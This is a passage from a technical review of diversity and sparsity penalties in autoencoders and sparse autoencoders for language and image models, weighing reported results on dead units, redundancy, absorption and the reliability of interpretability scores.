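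The filter images don't help much here, because with initial weights as small as 0.003, a unit that died early would look almost blank under either penalty, at least on a common grey scale.

The errors that Ayinde and colleagues do report come from a separate network, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained with τ at 0.05 instead of 0.4. These are averages over five runs:

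| Method | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.88% | 1.94% |
| L2 | 0.46% | 1.74% |
| OrthoReg | 0.02% | 1.70% |
| divReg | 0.05% | 1.32% |
| Dropout | 0.49% | 1.23% |

Dropout misclassified nine fewer images in 10,000 than divReg. The difference is small, but it is several times the standard deviation of either result. Ayinde and colleagues don't discuss it, because they compare dropout only with L1, and divReg only with L2 and OrthoReg. Their best result on MNIST, an error of 1.10%, came from a variant that combines divReg with dropout of redundant units. That is a reason to use the two together if accuracy is the goal, but it doesn't show which filters a person could interpret.

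### Static is diverse too

Even if divReg did keep all the filters dissimilar, they could still be unreadable. Two random filters with 784 weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, because 1/√784 = 0.036. Among the 32,640 pairs of 256 such filters, the largest magnitude would be around 0.15. An untrained autoencoder therefore has a divReg penalty of zero at τ = 0.4, even though all its filters are random noise.

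Ayinde and colleagues' observations also count against the third premise. In their classifier, OrthoReg removed all the positive correlations between filters, and they suggest that it did so too rigidly, which could produce noisy features. If so, pushing filters further apart can make them harder to read. A readable filter has to show something that occurs in the data, and only the reconstruction loss can make it do that.

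A diversity penalty can apply even to filters that are easy to recognize. For example, a vertical line three pixels wide and the same line shifted one pixel to the right share two of their three columns. Their cosine is therefore 0.67, well above divReg's threshold of 0.4. The autoencoder may need both filters to draw strokes in slightly different places, but satisfying divReg requires changing at least one of them, for instance by adding negative weights beside the line.

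The divReg filters may well have been the cleanest of the four sets in 2019, but if so, dissimilarity alone doesn't explain it.

### Results from other networks

Four years earlier, Cogswell and colleagues made a similar comparison that did include a plain autoencoder. They also used 256 ReLU units on MNIST. The mean squared error on the training images was 1.47 for the plain autoencoder, 0.98 with DeCov and 3.08 with dropout. A penalty normally makes the fit to the training data worse, so DeCov may have helped gradient descent find a better solution. The filters from DeCov and dropout looked clearly different, but Cogswell and colleagues don't say which were easier to interpret.

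They also found that the initial weights strongly affected how the filters looked. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the plain autoencoder's filters showed faint outlines of digits. With their software's default initial weights, which were about 36 times as large, the filters looked like noise. The plain autoencoder's filters in Srivastava and colleagues' study of dropout also looked like noise. How much a penalty appears to improve the filters may therefore depend on the initial weights, and Ayinde and colleagues report results for only one choice of initial weights.

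Later work on redundancy in autoencoders measured how useful the features were rather than how legible. *Reducing redundancy in the bottleneck representation of autoencoders* (Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2024) penalized covariance in the bottleneck, a narrow middle layer that holds the compressed input. On MNIST with 64 bottleneck units, the best setting reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.0596 to 0.0584, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

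The penalty had a clearer effect on classification. Laakom and colleagues labelled each example using the three training examples with the most similar bottleneck activations. With the best penalty strength for each dataset, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.8% on artificial data, from 76.3% to 79.0% on spoken letters, and from 56.4% to 57.9% on data about mutant proteins. On the protein data, one of the four strengths reduced accuracy slightly. Reducing redundancy can make a compressed representation more useful. But the bottleneck comes after two other layers, so its weights can't be drawn as pictures of the input, and the experiments didn't test whether a person could interpret the units.

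An earlier version, *Reducing Redundancy in the Bottleneck Representation of the Autoencoders* (Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2022), reports a much larger improvement on a small dataset of flower measurements, with reconstruction error falling by a third. This could easily be chance, because there were only five runs and the standard deviation of the plain autoencoder's error was half as large as its average.

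Both versions print the penalty as a sum of covariances, without squaring them as DeCov does. Taken literally, this formula has no lower limit. Two units that activate on different inputs have a negative covariance. Scaling up their activations makes it ever more negative, and shrinking the decoder weights to match keeps the reconstruction unchanged. The reported errors show no sign of this, so the code may differ from the formula, or training may have stopped too early for it to matter. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to find out which.

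The evidence on whether weight-based penalties improve classification is mixed. Ayinde and colleagues found that divReg reduced the error on ImageNet from 26.8% to 26.3%. Laakom and colleagues later tried several penalties on weights, including divReg and OrthoReg, with four ImageNet classifiers. The weight penalties sometimes increased the error, whereas DeCov and their own penalty on activations reduced it. However, they appear to have used a strength of 0.001 for every method. Ayinde and colleagues had used 10 for divReg, so this was hardly a fair test of it.

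## Whether diversity penalties make language-model features easier to read

Several recent penalties make the units of language-model SAEs much more distinct and reduce absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases where both apply. But the scores researchers use for legibility have barely changed, partly because of what they measure.

### Measuring legibility without pictures

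The usual measure is the labelling score, which shows how well a language model can predict from a unit's description whether the unit fires on new passages. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) used 50 passages that activated the unit and 50 that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model with three people on 30 units. The people made the same predictions 97.3% of the time, and their scores for the units had a correlation of 0.74 with the model's.

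In a variant called fuzzing, the model sees two passages and has to pick the real one. In the other, random tokens have replaced the tokens that activate the unit most.

An SAE can have a good average labelling score and still contain many dead and redundant units. The test scores each unit separately, so two copies of an interpretable unit both score well. Korznikov and colleagues left dead units out of their sample. The test can also miss absorption. A unit for country names that fails to fire on "France" loses points only if a test passage mentions France.

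Sparse probing takes a concept with known labels, such as the language of a text, picks the k units most closely related to it, and trains a classifier on those units alone. With k = 1, the classifier does well only if a single unit covers the concept, so splitting and absorption should both lower the score. The first-letter task described earlier tests for absorption specifically.

For image models, researchers use a monosemanticity score, which needs no descriptions. It is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate a unit, weighted by the product of each pair's activations. Suppose three images activate a unit at 1, 1 and 0.2. The similarity is 0.9 between the first two images and 0.3 between the third and each of the others. The score is (0.9 + 0.06 + 0.06) / (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.73.

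### Which scores are reliable

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests from SAEBench, a standard collection that Chanin had helped to build. One part of the audit ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, which has about 65,000 units. Any variation in the results had to come from the test. From this variation Chanin calculated how far apart two single results must be before the difference is likely to be real:

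| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 unit | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Older sparse probing, 1 unit | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 units | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

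Scores also vary between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and checked which scores reliably distinguished the variants. Only 7 of 34 did, and labelling was not among them. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes, and one from RAVEL, a test that changes one fact about a person or place and checks whether related facts stay the same.

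The last two tests in the table did worst. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men. They then switch off the units related to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the units related to one class and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. When Chanin switched off 500 units, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends using neither test.

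The audit doesn't cover absorption, because the absorption test detects one fault and doesn't measure overall quality. It also can't show whether labelling scores track the true features, because the artificial data for that check have no meaning that can be put into words.

### OrtSAE

OrtSAE adds a penalty on similar decoder vectors. At each training step, it divides the units at random into chunks. For each unit it finds the most similar decoder vector in the same chunk, squares the cosine, and averages the squares over all units:

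penalty = average over i of (max cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))², with j ≠ i in the same chunk

The chunks save computation. With 65,536 units in 8 chunks, two near-copies land in the same chunk about once in eight steps, which is often enough to push them apart over a long training run. Training took 4% to 11% longer than without the penalty. Unlike divReg, the penalty has no threshold, and it doesn't act on opposite vectors, because it uses the largest cosine, not the largest absolute value.

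Korznikov and colleagues trained OrtSAEs on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. They compared the OrtSAEs with L1, Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more units than others. OrtSAE is BatchTopK with the penalty added. At an average of 70 active units, the researchers report that OrtSAEs had 9% more distinct features, 65% less absorption and 15% less composition.

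In the comparison, 9% of OrtSAE's decoder vectors had no match in the BatchTopK autoencoder, meaning that their cosine with every vector there was below 0.2, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's vectors had no match in OrtSAE. An unmatched unit need not represent anything. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would also count as unmatched, since its highest cosine with any of 65,536 vectors would typically be about 0.09. The 9% may also include dead units. Jin and colleagues found that 4.61% of units were dead in an OrtSAE of the same size on the same layer, so dead units could make up as much as half of the 9% if they were counted.

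Composition has a similar weakness. It measures how well a small second autoencoder can reconstruct the decoder vectors, on the theory that vectors combining several features are easier to compress. Random vectors are very hard to compress, so pushing vectors apart lowers the composition rate whether or not the units mean anything.

The fall in absorption is better evidence because the test depends on which units fire and how they affect the model's answer. The absorption rate fell by 0.17, which implies a drop from about 0.26 to 0.09. It fell by 57% on a later layer of Gemma and by 53% on Llama 3 8B. Matryoshka autoencoders had even less absorption but reconstructed the activations less well. On the later Gemma layer, they explained 81.1% of the variance, compared with 83.6% for OrtSAE and 84.3% for BatchTopK.

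Labelling scores for 1,000 live units per autoencoder were about the same for OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka at every level of sparsity. Sparse probing and RAVEL showed no clear difference either. Korznikov and colleagues report a 6% improvement in spurious correlation removal, but that is one of the two tests that Chanin rejects.

One example helps explain why labelling scores stay level. A BatchTopK unit fired only on the word "Queen", and its decoder vector was close to a combination of the decoder vectors of two OrtSAE units, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. The BatchTopK unit was already easy to label correctly. With OrtSAE, the unit for royal titles also fires on "Queen", but a labelling test of the "Queen" unit doesn't measure that improvement.

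### C²R

Jin and colleagues penalize similar units according to how they fire. Let Zᵢ be the list of unit i's activations on a batch, and let j be the unit whose decoder vector is closest to dᵢ. The penalty is the average over all units of

ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖₂ + ‖Zⱼ‖₂)

where ρ is the cosine of the two decoder vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative.

The lengths in the bracket discourage splitting a feature between units that fire on different inputs. Suppose a feature appears with strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one unit represents all of them, its list of activations has length √100 = 10. If two units take 50 inputs each, their lengths add up to 2√50 ≈ 14.1. Activation L1 is 100 either way, so it doesn't favour the single unit. Two exact copies that fire together at half strength have lengths that add up to 5 + 5 = 10, so the bracket alone doesn't discourage them. The factor ρ² does, because it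 is 1 for copies and close to zero for units with no near neighbour.

The experiments used BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 units on the same Gemma layer as OrtSAE. The following results are for 100 active units and, except for the dead units, are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption rate | Labelling score | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.931 | 0.06% |
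| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.931 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.930 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.931 | 0.90% |

The cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour fell by more than two thirds, but the labelling score didn't change. The difference in absorption between C²R and OrtSAE is within the uncertainty of the five runs, though both clearly improved on BatchTopK.

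Both penalties left more dead units than BatchTopK alone. Jin and colleagues argue that a penalty of equal strength on all units can push a rarely active or new unit away from a useful direction before the unit settles there. C²R penalizes such units less because it scales with their activations. It may still kill some, since the autoencoder can lower the penalty by dropping one of two similar units.

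In other settings C²R seemed to improve labelling. Adding it to TopK raised the score from 0.876 to 0.923, but the baseline may have been unusually poor, because another TopK autoencoder, trained without C²R on twice as much text, scored 0.920. Adding C²R to AbsTopK, a variant that allows negative activations, raised the score from 0.676 to 0.758. Most of the remaining differences are too small to interpret, since the spread of the five runs suggests that two single runs have to differ by about 0.03 before the difference means much.

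Two versions of C²R that Jin and colleagues tried and rejected are the strongest sign that distinctness and labelling scores measure different things. One dropped the factor ρ², and the other applied the penalty to all pairs of units instead of nearest neighbours. Both made the decoder vectors more alike than in BatchTopK, with average nearest-neighbour cosines of 0.43 and 0.57. Yet they had the highest labelling scores in the comparison, 0.987 and 0.949, against 0.921 for BatchTopK. They also reconstructed the activations worse, especially the first. Apparently an autoencoder's units can be very easy to interpret partly because the autoencoder represents less.

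Similarly, each increase in the strength of the C²R penalty made the vectors more distinct, but the labelling score peaked at 0.950 under a weak penalty and fell to 0.917 under the strongest.

### Training with a second autoencoder

Leask and colleagues had used a second autoencoder, or meta-SAE, to break finished units into parts. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two together. The small second autoencoder learns to reconstruct the decoder vectors of the main one, and the main one pays a penalty for vectors that are easy to reconstruct:

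penalty = average over i of exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the second autoencoder's copy of dᵢ, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the copy gets worse. The penalty is 1 for a perfect copy and, with σ² = 1, 0.61 for a copy with a squared error of 0.5. Training alternates between ten steps for the main autoencoder and five for the second. This penalty can discourage a vector that is a combination of several others but doesn't closely resemble any one of them, which OrtSAE would miss.

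Levinson tested the method on GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 units in the main autoencoder and 1,800 in the second, and compared it with the same BatchTopK autoencoder without the penalty. The fuzzing score, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, which means the judge picked the real passage about 62.4% of the time instead of 61.5%. Dead units fell from two to zero, a change too small to mean anything. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

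The gain in fuzzing is statistically clear across 20,456 matched pairs of units, but the units come from one pair of autoencoders, so they can't show how much the score varies between training runs. Levinson's measure of distinctness, the average strength of the correlation between two units' firing, shows why this matters. It fell by 7.5% with the penalty, from 0.00227 to about 0.00210. To check for chance variation, Levinson trained four more ordinary autoencoders, which averaged about 0.00215. Levinson cites the small differences among these four as evidence for the effect, but the penalty's advantage over them is only about 2%, unless they were measured differently.

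The individual examples are also mixed. The ordinary autoencoder had one unit for the word "too", with a fuzzing score of 0.727. The new one had separate units for "too" meaning "excessively", which scored 0.681, and "too" meaning "also", which scored 0.174. The split would be useful to someone studying the two meanings, but neither new unit is easier to label than the original.

On Gemma 2 9B, the fuzzing score rose by 8.6% with the same settings. Levinson tried several settings on this model, but only these gave a clear improvement, and the autoencoders had not finished training.

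### Bi-orthogonality in hierarchical autoencoders

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) design an autoencoder that groups specific concepts under general ones. Each top-level unit has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that unit is active. For example, a unit for marriage has more specific units under it for engagements and divorces.

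Their loss includes a bi-orthogonality term that grows with the dot products wᵢ · dⱼ (i ≠ j) between each top-level unit's filter wᵢ and the other units' decoder vectors dⱼ. Each product measures how much unit j's part of the reconstruction would change unit i's pre-activation if one fed the reconstruction back into the encoder. If all the products are zero, the units don't interfere with one another.

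The hierarchical autoencoders had less absorption than TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and reused more units across languages. For the same sentence in English and French, the sets of eight most active units differed by 8.4 units on average, compared with 9.8 for TopK (16 would mean no overlap). But these comparisons change the whole design, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the bi-orthogonality term.

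Muchane and colleagues tested the diversity penalty separately on a smaller problem, the vectors that Gemma uses to choose its next word. They compared the features for a range of words with and without the penalty, and concluded that it wasn't necessary for interpretability. They kept it because it reduced the number of dead units. In the main experiments it did this about as well as the usual auxiliary loss, and either one kept the share of dead units well below 1%.

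OrtSAE had the opposite effect on dead units, perhaps because its penalty acts only on decoder vectors, which don't determine whether a unit fires. The bi-orthogonality term also moves filters, so, like divReg, it can revive a silent unit by chance.

### What sparsity can do without a diversity penalty

The best recent case for sparsity alone comes from image models. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) add a sparsity penalty to TopK, although TopK was partly meant to make such penalties unnecessary. They tried two versions, both applied to the activations before TopK selects the largest.

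Suppose k is 2 and four units have activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. The first penalty adds up the activations that TopK discards, here 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The decoder never uses these values, but lowering them still changes the autoencoder, because each unit uses the same filter on every image. A unit has to become more selective to stay near zero on images where it isn't needed.

The second penalty divides the sum of the activations by their Euclidean length, which gives 6.5/3.77 = 1.72. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues used this ratio to measure the sparsity of filters. Its square, about 3, is roughly the number of strongly active units. Scaling all the activations down doesn't change the ratio, so the penalty avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty on activations causes.

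Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 units on the outputs of three image models for two collections of photographs. The table shows the results for one collection, Open Images, with k = 64. Each cell gives the average monosemanticity score, followed by the number of dead units.

| Image model | TopK | With the first penalty | With the second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.386; 2 | 0.424; 1 | 0.401; 10 |
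| SigLIP2 | 0.519; 140 | 0.545; 83 | 0.522; 254 |
| ViT | 0.129; 0 | 0.217; 0 | 0.195; 1 |

The first penalty raised monosemanticity in all 18 combinations of model, collection and k, while reconstruction stayed about the same. This penalty usually left fewer dead units than TopK alone, while the second penalty usually left more. Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its monosemanticity on separate validation images. This favours the penalties somewhat, but the improvement held over a wide range of strengths.

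The score arguably favors units that fire on images the image model already treats as similar. A second measure instead uses human labels to calculate the share of a unit's activating images that belong to the unit's most common category. For ViT with k = 32, this share rose from 24% to 38% with the first penalty.

Both penalties apply only to units that TopK selected at least once in the current batch. In one CLIP autoencoder, the first penalty left 2,514 units dead without this restriction and 40 with it. Little opposes the penalty as it pushes down the activations of units that TopK never selects.

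These results show that a sparsity penalty can make units more coherent without any term that compares the units. They don't show that sparsity works better than a diversity penalty, because Jacquier and colleagues didn't test one. Their experiments also didn't use language models.

### Is there room for so many distinct directions?

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, at most 2,304 vectors can all be perpendicular to one another. An SAE with 65,536 units therefore can't satisfy an orthogonality penalty completely. But it can come close. For m vectors of length one in n dimensions, the Welch bound gives a lower limit on the largest absolute cosine between any two:

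largest |cos| ≥ √((m/n − 1) / (m − 1))

With m = 65,536 and n = 2,304, the limit is 0.0205, which corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees. It may not be possible to reach this limit, but even random vectors have a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09, and the averages for OrtSAE and C²R are only slightly higher. A lack of room therefore does not explain BatchTopK's average of 0.33.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) took an existing TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, trained it further with a penalty on the squared dot products of its decoder vectors, and then adapted the language model to work with it. A judge tried to match each unit's description to one of five passages and succeeded between 37% and 47% of the time, with no significant difference between penalty strengths.

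The penalty made the units more useful for changing the model's behaviour, even if the more distinct units were no easier to read. Miller and colleagues replaced the unit for one first name with the unit for another while the model solved arithmetic problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty, and accuracy was about the same.

A more serious objection is that related concepts may really have similar directions. According to work that Muchane and colleagues build on, a language model represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a remainder specific to corgis. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, "corgi" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.71, and "corgi" and "greyhound" have a cosine of 0.5. An autoencoder can still avoid similar decoder vectors by using one unit for "dog" and one for each remainder. The "dog"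 unit then fires on corgis too, as a reader would expect. This may be how OrtSAE and C²R reduce absorption.

The solution fails when the shared part isn't itself a concept. Levinson found that too strong a penalty made units fire together more, and suggests that the penalty was forcing apart directions that are related in the data. Jin and colleagues likewise warn that C²R may suppress real features whose directions partly overlap.

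A diversity penalty might make features for the days of the week, which form a circle, harder to read. If the days are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so the penalty would push apart seven units that each represented one day. Four units in two opposite pairs could describe the same circle without any two being similar, but a reader would then have to identify Tuesday from the activations of two units.

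## What dead and redundant features cost an interpreter

A dead unit does no harm in a finished autoencoder. Its activation is zero, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and deleting it doesn't change the output. It also can't mislead an interpreter, because a unit that no text activates never gets a label. Bouchacourt and Brison's medical search system is consistent with this: AuxK removed nearly all of its dead units, and the results on the training collection stayed about the same.

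Most of this is true, but it compares an autoencoder with the same autoencoder with its dead units deleted. Someone who trained 32,000 units wants to know what they would have found if every unit had worked. Deletion is also safe only for inputs like those in the test. The "dead" units that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied still fired occasionally, and deleting such a unit changes the reconstruction whenever the unit would have fired.

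Dead units can also make the number of live units misleading. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026), an SAE with 4,096 units learned to reconstruct messages between AI agents, but only 50 units ever fired. The paper warns against treating these 50 as the agents' vocabulary, because the training may have failed or the data may vary in too few directions.

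The small number of live units also makes different tasks look alike. For an average pair of the nine tasks, 91% of the units active in either task were active in both. But if each task used 47 of the 50 units, any two tasks would share at least 44, an overlap of at least 88%, even if the tasks had nothing in common.

### How many units are left

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a feature as dead if it did not activate on any token in a sample of 10 million.

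| Units | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest autoencoder has eight times as many units as the middle one, but only 4.3 times as many live ones. Each additional unit also takes more computation to train, and some of that computation went to units that ended up dead.

The number of live units affects which concepts an autoencoder represents. Templeton and colleagues looked for units that stood for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three autoencoders, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own unit when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live units. Suppose a city's name appears once in 25 million tokens. An autoencoder with 34 million live units would probably have a unit for that city, but the actual 34-million-unit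 autoencoder has only about 12 million live units and probably doesn't. The evidence comes from only three autoencoders, but it suggests that researchers should quote the number of live units instead of the nominal width.

A test of 10 million tokens is short for an autoencoder of this size. A unit that fires on one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of staying silent throughout the test, so some of the 65% may be rare rather than dead. But units often fire weakly on related text, so they fire more often than the words they stand for appear.

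Dead units seem to be much less of a problem in recent SAEs for language models. *Qwen-Scope* reports that almost all of its SAEs finished training with a "negligible" number of dead units, but gives no figures. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 dead units out of 16,384 over 10 million activations. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) plot how often the units fire in a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, but don't state what share is dead.

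Much of the improvement probably comes from AuxK. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of units were dead with AuxK. Without it, 54% to 69% of units in ordinary SAEs were dead on Gemma 2 2B, and 61% to 83% on Qwen3-8B. The paper's proposed encoder, which scores inputs by cosine similarity, almost eliminated dead units on Gemma even without AuxK. The share of variance explained rose by 3.9% to 6.7%. This suggests that dead units make reconstruction worse, although the new encoder may also help in other ways.

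The nominal width can also be very misleading outside language models. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs of several sizes on 50,000 gradients from an image generator for the concept "monster". An SAE with 2,048 units had 1,497 that were active on at least one input, while the largest, with 65,536 units, had only 9,228. The last doubling added 32,768 units but increased the number of active units by only about 2,700. This is an extreme case, since the largest SAE had more units than training examples.

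### Concepts without a unit

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five units with the highest activations on the last token. Sonnet then described what each unit responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

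This search could miss a borough if its unit ranked sixth or got a vague description. The autoencoder can also represent a concept without giving it a unit of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that units for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Their result therefore shows that someone reading the list of labels won't find every borough, but it doesn't show that the reconstruction lacks the information.

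A reader's notes, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, compare 22 safety-related features from the smallest autoencoder with the published features of the largest and find related counterparts for only 7. A commenter replied that the published list wasn't exhaustive and bet that a full search would turn up counterparts for at least some of the others.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares SAEs with a simple classifier trained on a model's original activations for a small set of photographs. The classifier had an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE units reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU. The paper acknowledges that the classifier had the advantage of training on the labels, so the gap overstates what the SAEs lost.

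None of these results shows that dead units are the reason an SAE misses a concept. An SAE can also miss a concept because of how the model arranges it. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each type of encoder suits some arrangements and systematically misses concepts arranged in other ways, even when it has enough units.

Simon and colleagues' protein experiment is the best evidence that dead units themselves cause an interpreter to miss concepts. Mean-centering revived dead units and uncovered more concepts at the same width, but it might also have improved the units that were already alive.

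### Scores that leave out dead units

Labelling scores usually cover only units that fire often enough to test. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, scores up to 1,000 units per SAE on 5 million tokens. It first removes units estimated to activate fewer than 15 times. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page for one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, lists the same threshold. *ScopeSAE* (2026) averages the scores of 100 units randomly chosen from those that pass its activation filters.

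A good reason to leave dead units out is that any description of one would get a perfect score if the judge always predicted "does not fire". Zhang and Wang point out the same problem with very rare units, which may not fire on any passage in a random test sample.

But leaving dead units out of the average makes it hard to compare autoencoders. Suppose two SAEs have 10,000 units each. In the first, all units are live and 70% have accurate labels. In the second, 60% of the units are dead, and 80% of the rest have accurate labels. The second SAE scores higher, but it has only 3,200 accurately labelled units, compared with 7,000 in the first. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests using average scores to detect poor SAEs, but an average over live units can't detect this fault. Publishing the number of accurately labelled units alongside the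 average would reveal it.

The filters also remove live units. A unit that fires once in a million tokens would fire about five times on average in *DLM-Scope*'s sample, so it would almost never pass. The rare concepts that people build large SAEs to find may therefore go untested. Which units pass also depends on the text, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes "a small selection bias" from the choice of corpus.

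This could raise or lower the average. McDougall and colleagues found that rarer units were slightly easier to label, but Bricken and colleagues found almost nothing interpretable in their cluster of very rare units.

Sparse probing looks for the single unit that best matches a concept, so more live units mean more chances of a match by luck. Suppose a meaningless unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a given concept well. Among 32,768 independent units of this kind, the chance of at least one match is 96%. If 70% of them are dead, the chance falls to 63%. Lucky matches are a real concern. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose main parts kept their random initial values did about as well in single-unit probing as fully trained SAEs.

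*Size Doesn't Matter* compares SAEs in which at least 99% of units are live and reconstruction is nearly equal. Its encoder still did 14.6% better on sparse probing, so dead units can't explain that difference.

### When two units share a concept

Redundant units can make an important concept look unimportant. Suppose a language model is choosing between "Paris" and "Rome", and one concept raises the score of "Paris" by 4 through two equal units that each contribute 2. If nothing else favours either word, a score difference of g gives "Paris" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

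| Units switched off | Score difference | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 98% |
| one | 2 | 88% |
| both | 0 | 50% |

Switching off one unit removes half of the effect on the score but lowers the probability by only 10 percentage points, while switching off both lowers it by 48. A researcher who tests one unit at a time may conclude that the concept matters little, and adding the two separate results gives only 20 points. With ten equal units, switching off one would lower the probability by less than one percentage point.

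One remedy is to switch off all units with similar decoder vectors together. Another is to remove their shared direction from the model's activations.

Zhang and Wang tested two real units from a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M that overlap in a different way. One fired on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.74, but the units fired together only 7 times, out of 316 firings for the first and 57 for the second. Zhang and Wang then added the same amount of each decoder vector to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither unit was active. On average, the first raised the score of the word "aim" by 0.56 and the second by 0.61.

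Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Switching off the first unit would remove its contribution after "the" but leave the second unit's contribution after "whose". A reader could easily mistake one shared direction for two separate mechanisms. Sharding can also go unnoticed when few units are dead, because every shard is alive even though the SAE represents fewer distinct directions than it has units.

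Researchers are most likely to study the most active units, which are also the most redundant. In the median SAE that Zhang and Wang tested, units in the top quarter by share of activation overlapped, on average, with 1.64 times as many other units (at a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) as the average live unit did. Nobody seems to have counted how often this overlap leads researchers to dismiss a concept that matters.

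McDougall and colleagues ran into a more practical problem. When they combined SAEs from different layers to initialize a larger autoencoder, they kept selecting units that represented roughly the same concept, so they had to exclude units in later layers that resembled ones they had already chosen.

### Detectors that miss cases

Absorption makes a unit miss cases when someone uses it to detect a concept. In the earlier artificial example, "starts with S" appears alone on 20% of inputs and with "short" on another 5%. After absorption, the "starts with S" unit has no false positives, but it finds only 80% of the cases.

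The misses all involve "short", so on texts in which "short" is the only word that starts with S, the detector would find nothing. Testing it on a broad sample would overstate how well it works on those texts. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in many SAEs, so this problem is well established for the first-letter task. It is less clear how much it matters for more complicated concepts.

Absorption may not be the only reason units fail to fire. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, gave language models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added adjectives. Typically 20% to 60% of the units active on the noun switched off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and more switched off as the number of adjectives grew.

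SAEs with the Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption, behaved much like the others, though they should have lost noticeably fewer units if absorption were the main cause. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost units had been active at an earlier layer, so the model had not necessarily lost the information. Bolik and colleagues didn't test detectors, and the units that switched off may have had little to do with shovels. Still, their results are a reason to check a detector on many phrasings.

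### The knockoff test

A researcher who searches thousands of units for one that tracks a concept will find some that match by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried to control for this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each unit a fake counterpart. The fakes have the same correlations as the real units but contain no additional information about the labels.

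Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 units for Pythia-70M and selected the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A classifier then learned to tell positive from negative reviews using the 512 units and their fakes together. Each unit's score was

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight for the unit and β̃ⱼ its weight for the fake. A useless unit is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of scores below −τ therefore gives an estimate of how many useless units score above τ. Enkhbayar chose the lowest τ for which this estimate, plus one, was at most 10% of the units selected. The result was τ = 0.158, with 129 units selected, or 25%.

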